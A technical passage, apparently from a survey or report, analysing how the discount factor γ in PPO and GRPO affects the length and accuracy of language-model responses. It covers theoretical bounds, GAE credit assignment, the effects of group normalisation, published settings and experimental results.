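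Ayoub and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that still matches the undiscounted training accuracy. They suggest finding it by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate values according to whether accuracy has dropped. Bisection works if accuracy rises steadily with γ, but accuracy may not do so when response lengths vary. Suppose one policy answers 90% of prompts correctly, always in 501 tokens, and another answers 20% correctly in one token and a further 75% in 1,001 tokens. The second policy, at 95%, has the higher return when γ is below about 0.9976 or above about 0.9998, but not in between.

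Measurement error can also hide a loss of accuracy. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a search could easily miss the two-point loss in the example above.

### What the proven upper bound is worth

The appendix to Ayoub and colleagues' preprint gives an explicit bound, Theorem A.12, for policies that always choose their most probable token. It adapts Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound, which requires a policy to be optimal from every starting state, to accuracy averaged over a set of prompts. Let n be the number of states, where a state is a text so far together with its position, and let D be the smallest number that turns all the prompt probabilities into whole numbers when multiplied by it. For text generation with a 0/1 reward, the threshold is below 1 − η, where

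η = 1 / (2·N^(N/2 + 2)·(K + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and K = 2·D·n·4^n.

In the proof, the difference between two policies' returns is a fraction whose numerator, after scaling, is a polynomial in γ with integer coefficients. This polynomial always has a root at γ = 1, and any γ below 1 at which the policies tie is also a root. The distance between two different roots has a lower bound that depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients, so the tie must be at least η below 1.

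With one prompt and only ten states, η is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion texts that are only two tokens long. The bound therefore proves that a threshold exists but is useless for choosing γ.

Part of the looseness comes from the method. For deterministic problems, *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduces the exponent in Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the bound further, allowing 1 − γ to be as large as 1/1,849 for a deterministic problem with ten states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1. The proof compares policies that differ in a single state, and a restricted class of policies may contain no such pairs, so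 the result doesn't simply replace Theorem A.12. The allowed value of 1 − γ still shrinks exponentially as states are added. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic problems in which the gap between the threshold and one shrinks faster than any power of the number of states.

Those problems have rewards at many steps. A single 0/1 reward permits a much simpler bound on the γ that preserves accuracy. Suppose that there are k equally weighted prompts and that each policy always chooses its most probable token, so it gets each prompt either right or wrong. If one policy is more accurate than another, it gets at least one more prompt right. Its return is at least its accuracy times γ^(H−1), even if all its answers run to the cap, and the other policy's return is at most its own accuracy. The more accurate policy must therefore win whenever

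1 − γ < 1 / (k·(H − 1)).

For 1,000 prompts and a cap of 2,048 tokens, this is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. It doesn't depend on the number of possible texts, but it is still a worst case, in which the better policy always produces 2,048 tokens and the other always produces one.

### Discounting as a cost per token

Ayoub and colleagues also describe discounting as equivalent to a small negative reward for each step, and conclude that methods which penalize length directly should have similar guarantees. For a correct answer this is nearly exact, because

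γ^(L−1) = 1 − (1 − γ)·(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(L−2)).

Discounting lowers the answer's full reward of 1 by 1 − γ for the first token before the end, and by slightly less for each additional token. If (1 − γ)·L is small, these reductions are almost equal. At γ = 0.999, the thousandth reduction is 0.00037, a little over a third of the first. The previous section derived how much an extra turn reduces an agent's final reward. Ma and colleagues prove that it reduces any other rewards after that turn in the same way.

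A wrong answer receives no reward, so discounting doesn't penalize its length, whereas a fixed penalty per token does. Suppose that two policies are each right half the time. One uses 500 tokens when it is right and 5,000 when it is wrong, and the other always uses 600. Discounting gives the first policy a higher expected return at any γ below one, even though it averages 2,750 tokens, while a fixed penalty per token favors the second.

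Discounting and a flat per-token penalty also treat hard problems differently. If an immediate guess is right 1% of the time and 1,000 tokens of work raise this to 5%, the work has a discounted value of about 0.045 at γ = 0.9999, compared with 0.01 for guessing. With a flat penalty of 0.0001 per token, the work earns 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so guessing is better. A flat penalty therefore makes a policy give up sooner on problems it will probably fail, which saves computation but may also stop it from learning to solve them. As the penalty approaches zero, accuracy still comes first, but among equally accurate policies the penalty favors the one with the lowest mean length over all responses, instead of over only the correct ones.

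### Infinite classes and imperfect training

A network's weights can vary continuously, so the class of policies it can represent is effectively infinite. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the model as deployed, when it always chooses the most probable token. Because the text's length is capped, the model chooses at finitely many positions, so there are finitely many such policies. Training, however, optimizes a policy that samples its tokens. The theorem doesn't show that always choosing the most probable token from the best sampling policy gives the best deterministic policy.

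If the class of policies is infinite, there may be no γ below one that preserves full accuracy. Suppose that the policies lie on a smooth curve, with a setting a between 0 and 0.5, a success rate of 0.8 − a² and a length of 1,000 − 1,000a tokens. Near a = 0, a small increase in a shortens the answers and barely lowers accuracy. The value of a that maximizes the discounted reward is above zero for every γ below one, so some accuracy is always lost. When γ is close to one, this value is about 400·(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9999, the best policy's answers are 40 tokens shorter than at a = 0, and its success rate is 0.16 percentage points lower. Moving γ ten times closer to one makes the accuracy loss about a hundred times smaller. For a developer who can tolerate a small loss, the size of the loss matters more than the failure of the exact theorem.

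Exact optimization is the harder assumption to satisfy, because the theorem describes the best policy in the class and training may never find it. The closer γ is to one, the less a policy gains from shortening its answers. At γ = 0.99999, which is safe for the 80% and 78% policies, shortening correct answers by 600 tokens at 80% accuracy raises the return by less than 0.005. A training run that ends half a percentage point below the best possible return could therefore leave answers just as long. In practice, the useful range of γ lies between values that reduce accuracy and values too close to one to shorten answers, and the theory doesn't guarantee that this range is wide.

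Training can also settle on short answers before the model finds a longer method that works. Ayoub and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting a model first use long reasoning to find strategies and then compressing them. Their models gave shorter answers with roughly unchanged accuracy on most tests, which is evidence that a usable range of discounts existed for those tasks.

### Graded and negative scores

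With a reward model, R can take many values, and the expansion becomes

J ≈ average of R − (1 − γ) × average of R·(length − 1).

For a finite class of policies, the argument about polynomials still applies, so a γ close enough to one ranks policies by average score first. Ties go to the policy with the lowest average of R times length, which can favour longer answers even when every score is positive.

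Suppose that one policy always writes 500 tokens and scores 0.6, so its average of R times length is 300. Another writes 200 tokens half the time, scoring 0.8, and 1,000 tokens the other half, scoring 0.4. Its average score is also 0.6, but its average of R times length is 280. The second policy therefore has the higher average discounted reward, although it writes 600 tokens on average. Discounting reduces the reward for a long answer by less when its score is low, so it favours policies that write their extra tokens where they score worst.

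Negative scores reverse the discount's preference for shorter answers, as described in the previous section. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the discount favours, among equally accurate policies, those with shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

Adding a positive constant to every score favours short answers, as the previous section showed, so γ must also be closer to one to keep accuracy. The constant leaves the gap between the average scores unchanged but increases the amount that discounting subtracts for extra length. If a 600-token answer scores 0.60 and a 500-token answer scores 0.59, 1 − γ must be below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the longer answer to have the higher discounted score. After adding 2 to both scores, 1 − γ must be below about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

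### When the length term is a bias

For a 0/1 reward, the term (1 − γ)·p·(L − 1) in the expansion produces both the efficiency that Ayoub and colleagues want and the discounting bias. When two policies are both right 80% of the time, it favors the one with shorter correct answers, which doesn't reduce accuracy. At γ = 0.9999, it also favors a policy that is right 78% of the time in 400 tokens over one that is right 80% of the time in 1,000. This is a bias if the developer wanted the most accurate model and inherited γ from a default setting, though a developer willing to give up two points of accuracy to save 600 tokens could call it efficient.

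## How PPO and GRPO apply the discount, and what values published runs use

PPO uses γ to calculate each token's advantage. A value below one therefore takes effect without any change to the reward, and a developer can inherit it from a default setting. The usual form of GRPO doesn't use γ, so a developer who wants a discount has to multiply the reward by γ^L first.

### Generalized advantage estimation

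The standard way to calculate PPO's advantage for each token is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for their simulated robots.

GAE starts from the critic. Let V(s_t) be the return that the critic predicts just before token t, with V equal to zero once the text has ended. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the change in this prediction over one token, plus any reward:

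δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

If the critic predicts 0.60 before a token and 0.70 after it, and the token earns nothing, the TD error at γ = 1 is +0.10. The advantage adds up this error and all the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per token:

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

The second parameter, λ (lambda), also lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the change over the next token. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the actual return minus V(s_t). A lower λ makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the critic. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

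Suppose that the critic always outputs zero. Every TD error is then zero except the last, which is R, so a token k steps before the end has an advantage of

(γλ)^k·R.

The credit a token gets from the final reward depends only on the product of γ and λ, so training with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 gives each token the same credit as training with γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. In both cases, a token 14 steps before the end receives about half of the final reward, and a token 100 steps before it receives about 0.6%.

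### Why λ is not a second discount

γ and λ have different effects once the critic has learned something. γ controls what the critic learns to predict, while λ controls how much the algorithm relies on those predictions. GAE is a weighted average of estimates that use the actual rewards over the next token, the next two tokens and so on, plus the critic's prediction for any rewards after that. For a token k steps before the end, the estimate that uses the actual final reward has weight λ^k. At λ = 0.95 and k = 100, that weight is about 0.6%, and the other 99.4% is on estimates that rely on the critic.

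The earlier example of guessing or working through a problem shows the difference. A guess had a 60% chance of being correct, and an answer after 500 tokens of working had a 90% chance. Suppose the policy is equally likely to do either. At γ = 1, an accurate critic predicts 0.75 before the choice and 0.90 once the working has begun, so the first token of the working has a TD error of +0.15. The later TD errors average zero because the critic is accurate, so the expected advantage of starting to work is +0.15 at any λ.

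At γ = 0.999, the working is worth only 0.546, while the guess is still worth 0.60. An accurate critic now predicts 0.573 before the choice, so starting to work has an expected advantage of −0.027, again at any λ. The discount has therefore reversed the direction of the update, and PPO makes the working less probable.

If the critic outputs zero, however, λ shrinks the reward that earlier tokens receive, even at γ = 1, where the objective has no discount. At λ = 0.95, a token 500 steps before the end receives less than a hundred-billionth of the final reward, while a correct one-token guess receives all of it. Training would favour guessing until the critic improved. If the policy had stopped writing out its working by then, the critic would have few long answers to learn from.

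How serious this is depends on how the critic is initialized. Lambert says that developers commonly follow InstructGPT and initialize it from the reward model, so its first predictions needn't be near zero. Others add a new, randomly initialized output layer to the language model. Lambert's example code trains the critic towards its current prediction plus the GAE advantage. For a critic that outputs zero, this target is again (γλ)^k·R, so the first updates mostly change its predictions for the last few dozen tokens, and its predictions for earlier tokens come to reflect the score only over many updates. VAPO, a variant of PPO that Lambert describes, addresses this by training the critic in advance and adjusting GAE to the response's length.

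### Length preferences from λ at γ = 1

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that, even without a discount, λ below one makes PPO favour short responses when the final reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. Their theorem assumes that γ is one, that the only reward is a nonzero one at the end, and that the code averages a response's loss over its tokens. It also assumes that every TD error before the last is at most some small number ε, and that the last TD error, D, has the same sign as the reward. D is the final reward minus the critic's last prediction.

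The argument adds up the advantages of all the tokens. Each TD error counts in full towards the advantage of its own token, then with weight λ towards the one before, λ² towards the one before that, and so on. In a long response, the weights on the last TD error add up to nearly 1/(1−λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95. The last error therefore contributes about 20·D to the total however long the response is. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, gives

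average advantage ≈ D / (T·(1−λ)).

For D = 0.5, the average is 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. For D = −0.5, it is −0.1 and −0.01. PPO minimizes a loss that is roughly the negative of this average, so the short response has the lower loss when D is positive and the long one does when D is negative. At λ = 1, the last error counts T times, which cancels the division by T, so the main term no longer depends on length. Fatemi and colleagues advise against λ = 1 because errors in the critic's other predictions can add up in proportion to length, which they say makes training slower or unstable.

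The theorem is weak for long responses because the other TD errors can contribute up to 20·ε to the average. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this is smaller than the main term only if ε is less than a thousandth of D. But these errors can't all have the same sign unless the critic's predictions change along the way. At γ = 1, the TD errors of a response always add up to R − V(s_1), the final reward minus the critic's first prediction. The average advantage is therefore close to (R − V(s_1))/(T·(1−λ)), unless the predictions jump within the first few dozen tokens. This approximation also covers a verifier's score of zero, which the theorem leaves out. If the critic initially predicts a 40% chance of success, a wrong answer has a negative average advantage, which is closer to zero for longer answers.

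The theorem compares the losses of finished responses, whereas training changes the probabilities of their tokens, so the theorem doesn't prove that training favors a certain length. It does show that PPO pushes harder, per token, towards short correct answers and away from short wrong ones, which could plausibly change the average length over many updates. The result also depends on averaging the loss over the response, which is a separate source of length bias. Without that averaging, and with an accurate critic, λ doesn't change the expected update.

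Fatemi and colleagues also used PPO to train a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it had consistently failed to solve. Every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell, which is the direction the theorem predicts for negative rewards. But the correlation can't separate the effect of λ from that of averaging over length, and any penalty on a whole response also makes its end token less probable.

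They recommend using λ instead of γ to shorten responses. One reason is that a discount makes the critic's correct predictions differ from token to token, which enlarges the TD errors. This objection seems weak, because the TD error multiplies the next prediction by γ, which cancels the difference once the critic has learned the discounted values. Their stronger reason is that if the necessary reasoning is too long, the discount can make the reward for a correct answer too small to learn from. Even so, they prefer discounting to a fixed penalty per token, because the penalty could teach a model to end its response before solving the problem.

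### The factor that common code leaves out

With a critic that outputs zero and λ = 1, PPO gives token t the credit γ^(T−t)·R. This isn't the exact gradient of the discounted objective. The objective measures value from the first token, and a choice at token t comes t − 1 steps later, so the exact gradient multiplies the credit by another factor of γ^(t−1):

γ^(t−1) · γ^(T−t)·R = γ^(T−1)·R.

When the update includes the factor γ^(t−1), every token in the response has the same weight. Treating the whole response as one action with a reward of γ^(T−1)·R gives the same update. With a discount, the token-by-token and whole-response updates therefore differ only when the code leaves out γ^(t−1), as it usually does.

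For a correct answer of 1,000 tokens at γ = 0.999, the exact gradient gives every token a weight of 0.368. The common code gives the first token a weight of 0.368, the 500th about 0.61 and the last 1. Early tokens therefore receive less credit than late ones, even though the whole answer may depend on a method chosen early on.

Actor-critic algorithms have one discount in the policy's update and another in the critic. In theory the two should be equal, but practitioners usually set the first to one and the second below one (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022, *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*). *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) says they leave the discount out of the policy's update for stability and lower variance, and that the update then loses the guarantees of stochastic gradient descent. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is still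 an open problem what the resulting update optimizes.

Leaving out the factor γ^(t−1) doesn't remove the discounting bias, because at any given position the factor is the same whether the policy stops or continues, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two. Leaving it out does change how much each position counts. In the exact gradient at γ = 0.999, a choice at token 1,000 counts 0.368 times as much as one at the first token, whereas in the common code they count equally. If a policy could adjust its probabilities in every state separately, this difference in weighting wouldn't affect which policy is best.

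A neural network uses the same weights at every position, so improving one choice may worsen another. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) gives an example in which a single parameter sets the probability of an action in every state. The update without the factor moves steadily towards the policy that is worst under both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee that the common implementation improves either objective.

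Zhang and colleagues tested why practitioners nevertheless do well with it. They trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks, with the critic's discount set to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1, and measured the undiscounted return over 30 runs of each version. The best discount was always below one, and a discount of one usually reduced performance. Discounting reduces noise, which explains part of this result. When the critic had a discount of one, giving it additional sampled transitions to learn from made performance significantly worse in four of the six tasks. This suggests that useful features are also harder for a network to learn when it has to predict the distant future.

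Restoring the omitted factor improved performance in tasks that the researchers designed so that the reward changed sign partway through. They turned GAE off in all these experiments, so the results don't show how λ interacts with the discount. The results also give little support for discounting in text tasks, because the standard robot tasks give rewards throughout an episode. A critic that ignores the distant future still has nearby rewards to predict in those tasks, unlike a critic for text with a single final reward.

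### Discounting in GRPO

In GRPO, all the tokens of a response share one advantage, and its calculation ignores delay, so changing a γ setting may have no effect. To discount, a developer multiplies each final reward by γ^L before comparing the responses in a group. This gives every token in a response the same weight, as the exact gradient does, which avoids the problem of the missing factor.

The division by the group's standard deviation creates a different problem. Suppose that a group contains three correct answers, of 400, 500 and 600 tokens, and that γ is 0.9999:

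| Length | Discounted reward | Minus the group mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.9608 | +0.0095 | +1.23 |
| 500 | 0.9512 | 0.0000 | 0.00 |
| 600 | 0.9418 | −0.0095 | −1.22 |

The discount produces advantages of about 0.01 before they are divided by the standard deviation. Because the standard deviation is only 0.0078, the division raises the largest advantages above one in size. Moving γ closer to one reduces the reward differences and the standard deviation together, so the advantages are still about +1.22, 0 and −1.22 at γ = 0.999999, and they drop to zero only at exactly γ = 1. Answers of 499, 500 and 501 tokens would also receive nearly the same advantages, so a length difference of one token can affect the advantages as much as a difference of 100.

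Implementations reduce this effect slightly. Lambert's example code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses, and adds 0.0001 to it to avoid dividing by zero. This gives the shortest and longest answers advantages of about +0.99 and −0.99 at γ = 0.9999, and about +0.50 and −0.50 at γ = 0.999999. The added constant makes the effect small only when γ is even closer to one. For example, it reduces the advantages to about ±0.09 at γ = 0.9999999.

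The long answer in this group is correct, but its negative advantage makes all its tokens less probable, including those in sound reasoning steps. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a negative advantage in GRPO also favours a lower probability for the token that ends the response. The penalty therefore pushes the policy away from stopping at 600 tokens, although the other answers push it towards stopping earlier.

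The effect is much smaller when the group contains a wrong answer. Adding one to the example gives the correct answers advantages of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, and the wrong one −1.73. The shortest correct answer's advantage exceeds the longest's by 0.05 instead of 2.45. The standard deviation here mostly reflects correctness, so the gap does shrink towards zero as γ approaches one. Discounting therefore has its strongest effect on prompts that the model answers correctly every time.

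Dividing by the standard deviation means that a γ close to one may not keep the length bias small. The previous section showed that accuracy comes first when γ is close enough to one, because the effect of length shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. The division removes that shrinkage in every group where all the answers are correct, so the policy no longer optimizes the discounted return to which that result applies.

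GRPO's normalization can even favour the policy with the lower return. Suppose that short answers to a prompt take 400 tokens and are correct 98% of the time, while long answers take 500 tokens and are always correct. At γ = 0.9999, their average discounted rewards are 0.942 and 0.951, so the long answers have the higher return. If each group contains four answers of each kind, all eight are correct in 92% of groups, and the short answers receive an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. In most of the other groups, one short answer is wrong. It receives about −2.65 and each correct answer about +0.38, the values that Fatemi and colleagues calculate for seven correct answers out of eight. Averaged over all groups, the short answers still have the higher advantage.

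Averaged over all groups, short answers have an advantage about 1.8 higher than long ones. The update therefore favours short answers, even though they are less accurate and have a lower discounted reward on average. This would still happen with γ closer to one, until the rewards' standard deviation became small relative to the constant added to it in the denominator. If the algorithm subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, long answers would correctly have the higher advantage, by about 0.01.

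Some variants of GRPO avoid the problem. Dr. GRPO, which Lambert describes, omits the division by the standard deviation. DAPO discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, because such groups contain no information about correctness. This removes the groups where the length effect is strongest, if the code checks for them before applying the discount. After the discount, a check for rewards of exactly 1 would miss the all-correct groups, because their rewards would be 0.9608, 0.9512 and 0.9418.

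If the verifier gives zero for wrong answers, the discounted rewards in a group of wrong answers are all zero, so the division has no differences to enlarge. If wrong answers score −1, the longest has the highest discounted reward, and the division gives it an advantage of about +1.22 in a group with these three lengths. Training would then push strongly towards longer wrong answers on problems the model can't solve.

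### Published settings

Most published accounts of language-model training describe γ = 1 as the normal choice. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks use it, and they cite InstructGPT and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that the usual formulation, which includes γ = 1, works well. Fatemi and colleagues describe γ = 1 with λ = 0.95 as common in PPO. Lambert's example code for the critic and GAE lets the user set γ, with a comment that it is often 1.0 for language models.

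In some early work, a discount couldn't have favoured short outputs because all outputs of a task had the same length. OpenAI's 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* defines the output of a task as a sequence of exactly n tokens, so any discount would multiply all the final rewards by the same factor. A discount could still have reduced the credit given to early tokens.

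One exception is *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), whose training settings include PPO with γ = 0.98 and λ = 0.95. At this γ, an answer of 100 tokens keeps about 13% of its final reward, and an answer that scores 1.0 has a lower discounted reward than one that scores 0.8 if it is more than 11 tokens longer. Accuracy on two sets of arithmetic problems was slightly lower with γ = 1, so the lower γ did no obvious harm there.

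*Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) may be another exception. Its researchers used PPO to train GPT-Neo models to continue a text differently from the original. They write that their environment differs from a bandit environment only in that the bandit has γ = 0.95 "instead of" 1. Taken literally, this means that their own runs had no discount. But a bandit has no delayed reward to discount, so they may have meant that their own runs used 0.95. At that value, a token 50 steps before the end would receive less than 8% of the final reward, even with λ = 1.

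Ayoub and colleagues deliberately chose a γ below one. Ma and colleagues discount per turn, so their values aren't comparable with a γ applied per token.

### The reasons for γ = 1

Yang and colleagues support γ = 1 by noting that the return of a finite response is then finite, and that it doesn't depend on length when the only reward comes at the end. The first fact shows only that γ = 1 is mathematically acceptable, but the second is a reason to choose it if the developer doesn't want γ to influence length. They also suggest studying whether a discount works better alone or together with a length penalty in the reward.

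Lambert's main reason for using γ = 1, described earlier, is that the score applies to the whole response. In his discussion of GAE, he adds that γ = 1 is common because the episodes are short sequences of tokens. This second reason fits a chat reply of a few hundred tokens better than a reasoning model's answer of 10,000 or more. But if accuracy is the goal, the case for γ = 1 is stronger for long answers, because even γ = 0.9999 removes 63% of the reward over 10,000 tokens.

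### How often the bias can arise

If these descriptions of common practice are right, most training runs on single responses set γ to exactly one and so have no discounting bias. But the descriptions come from a survey and a textbook, not from a count of configuration files. Lambert also notes that the developers of the most complex recent models haven't released full details of their training, so their settings are unknown.

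Developers are most likely to introduce a discount by accident when they take PPO code or settings from robotics, where a γ of 0.99 is common. Lambert reports that open-source RLHF tools differ widely in their implementation details, so two libraries may not treat γ the same way. An accidental discount is less likely in GRPO, because a developer has to multiply the reward by γ^L deliberately. If the developer does this and keeps the division by the standard deviation, the resulting preference for short answers may be much stronger than the value of γ suggests.

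## Experiments that varied the discount for single responses

Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models with a discounted reward for correctness and got shorter answers at nearly the same accuracy. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that accuracy fell when they discounted the reward for correctness. The results are compatible because the teams chose the discount factor γ differently and used different reward scales.

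### How Ayoub and colleagues applied the discount

Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO and gave each response the reward

γ^K × (correctness reward) + (formatting reward),

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Their prompt told the model to put its reasoning between tags, and K counts only the tokens between them. The tags and the final answer therefore cost nothing. They mention that existing libraries with a discount setting, such as ByteDance's VERL, discount the formatting reward too.

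The weight of the KL penalty and the interval for replacing the reference model were chosen to give the undiscounted model its best accuracy. Training with the discount used the same values, which, if anything, favours the undiscounted model.

Shorter responses give a model fewer tokens to learn from per prompt. Where this mattered, the researchers either sampled more responses per prompt for the discounted model or fewer for the undiscounted one, so that both processed a similar number of tokens. This makes the comparison fair in terms of compute, but it also gives the discounted model a larger group of responses per prompt. GRPO then compares each response with a less noisy average, which may explain some of the discounted models' accuracy.

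The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and tested every resulting model with ten more. They trained Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B on part of the DeepScaleR dataset and tested them on four other datasets, averaging the results over five seeds. Responses could be up to 786 tokens long on GSM8K, 2,048 on MATH and 4,096 on DeepScaleR.

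| Model | Test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discount | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
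| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons, by 13% to 43%. On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that these models were generating unnecessary tokens.

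The accuracy gains of the larger models are much less certain. AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's rise from 14.0% to 19.3% means it solved an average of 5.8 problems instead of 4.2. The models also always chose the most probable token at test time, so the five evaluation seeds should give nearly the same answers and add little information. On the Olympiad problems, both models became slightly less accurate, with Phi-4 losing 1.2 points.

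The discount also shortened wrong answers, although it didn't directly reward the models for this. It cut Phi-4's average answer length on the AIME problems from 1,264 tokens to 800. Without the discount, Phi-4 got 86% of the problems wrong, and if its correct answers were at or below the average length, its wrong ones averaged at least 1,264 tokens. With the discount, its wrong answers averaged at most 992 tokens, a limit that assumes the correct ones used none. The model has no advance information about which attempts will succeed, so the brevity it learned from correct answers probably carries over to wrong ones.

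### What the selection of γ leaves out

For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues trained with several values of γ. They discarded any value that gave lower training accuracy than γ = 1, then reported whichever remaining value gave the shortest responses. This is a sensible way to choose γ in practice. Because it relies on training accuracy, it doesn't guarantee accuracy on test problems, so the close match on GSM8K and MATH is a real result.

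Because the table reports results for only the selected values of γ, it can't show what an untuned γ would do. It would look the same if most of the values had ruined accuracy and one had not. The selected values don't appear in the paper's text or tables, so a developer who inherits γ = 0.99 or 0.999 can't tell whether these results apply.

At γ = 0.999, a policy that uses 48 fewer reasoning tokens can drop from 91.1% to 86.8% accuracy and still receive the same discounted reward. Qwen2.5 7B shortened its reasoning by about that much on GSM8K without losing accuracy. Either its γ was closer to one, or the model could do this without having to give up accuracy.

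The second explanation fits what Fatemi and colleagues found in models they had not trained to be brief. Phi-4's correct answers on 500 MATH problems averaged 529 tokens, and its wrong answers averaged 1,107. On the 2024 AIME, the averages were 932 and 1,333. But harder problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so these averages don't show that a shorter answer to the same problem is more likely to be correct.

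If the GRPO code kept its usual division by the standard deviation, it is also hard to infer from γ how strongly the discount pushed the model towards shorter responses. That division magnifies the discount most in groups where every answer is correct, and such groups are common when a model is right 91% of the time.

### The sweep and the loss from discounting everything

In a separate experiment, Ayoub and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K with a range of discounts and plotted accuracy and length against 1 − γ. Stronger discounting reliably shortened the responses, and when it was strong enough, it also reduced accuracy. Their theory predicts this when γ is too far from one.

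The sweep covers one small model on one set of easy problems. The researchers had to raise the response limit to 1,536 tokens because so many outputs were reaching it. Shorter responses have an extra benefit for a model that often reaches the limit, so accuracy may begin to fall at a different value of γ for other models and limits.

They also tried discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out the tags that the verifier needed, or gave an answer that was too short, such as a large number with some zeros missing.

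A policy that maximised the discounted reward would keep the zeros. At γ = 0.99, omitting one token raises the reward for a correct answer by about 1%, but omitting a zero makes the answer wrong and loses the whole reward. The zeros more likely went missing because training made the model briefer in general, including in a few places where every token mattered. A discount can therefore reduce accuracy even where the best policy under that discount would be just as accurate.

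### Separate discounts for correctness and repetition

Yeo and colleagues studied much longer reasoning, letting the model generate up to 14,336 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, then trained it with PPO on the MATH training problems.

The reward for correctness already depended on length. For a correct answer, it was 2 if the answer was very short and fell gradually to 1 at the length limit. For a wrong answer, it was −10 if the answer was very short and rose to 0 near the limit. A response that reached the limit got −10. Each token in a 40-token passage that repeated an earlier passage also received a penalty of 0.05.

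The researchers changed the advantage calculation so that the correctness reward and the repetition penalty each had their own γ. They set λ to 1, so λ didn't reduce the credit that early tokens received. The results are percentages of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions (TheoremQA) and a general exam set (MMLU-Pro):

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
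|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The clearest comparison holds the repetition discount at 0.99. As the correctness discount goes from 1 to 0.999 to 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 falls from 57.8% to 55.2% to 47.9%, and accuracy on the other three tests also falls at each step. With a correctness discount of 0.99, the model scores lower on every test than it did before reinforcement learning.

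A mild discount on the repetition penalty, by contrast, improved three of the four scores. The penalty is applied at the repeated tokens, soon after the choices that caused the repetition. Without a discount, 200 repeated tokens lower the return of every earlier token by 10 points, including those in sound steps much earlier in the response. A discount limits most of the penalty's effect to the text just before the repetition. The correctness reward depends on the whole solution, so limiting its credit to the last part of the response is harmful.

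Yeo and colleagues also noticed that with a lower correctness discount, the model used the word "alternatively" more often and more quickly abandoned approaches that didn't soon lead to an answer. In one excerpt at γ = 0.99, the model works on an equation by considering fixed points, then whether a function is invertible, then the roots of a polynomial. It writes that the last "seems complicated" without having pursued any of them.

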